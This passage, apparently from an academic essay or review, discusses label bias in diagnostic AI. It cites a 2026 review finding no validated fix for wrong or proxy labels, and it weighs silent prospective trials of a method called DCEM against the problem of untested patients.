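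Little of this work seems to have reached research on fairness in diagnostic AI. In *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, Alluhaibi (2026) reviewed 87 publications and classified the sources of bias they reported, 19% of which were label and annotation problems. The review found no validated component for repairing wrong or proxy labels already in the training data. The usual remedies, such as reweighting groups or adjusting thresholds, treat the supplied labels as correct. Alluhaibi recommends that developers resolve serious doubts about the labels before trying to make a model fairer, but says the evidence does not favour any particular way of resolving them.

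The finding is limited in scope because most of the quantitative evidence concerned medical images, especially chest X-rays and skin photographs, and because the review did not assess noisy-label methods from outside its 87 publications. It still suggests that a hospital will not find a tested remedy in the diagnostic literature.

Chang and Wiens call for prospective evaluation before anyone relies on DCEM or a similar method, for instance by running the model alongside doctors without showing them its predictions. Such a silent trial would show whether the model works on new patients and records. But the doctors would still decide whom to test, so the hospital would learn nothing about the untested patients unless it tested some of them too.
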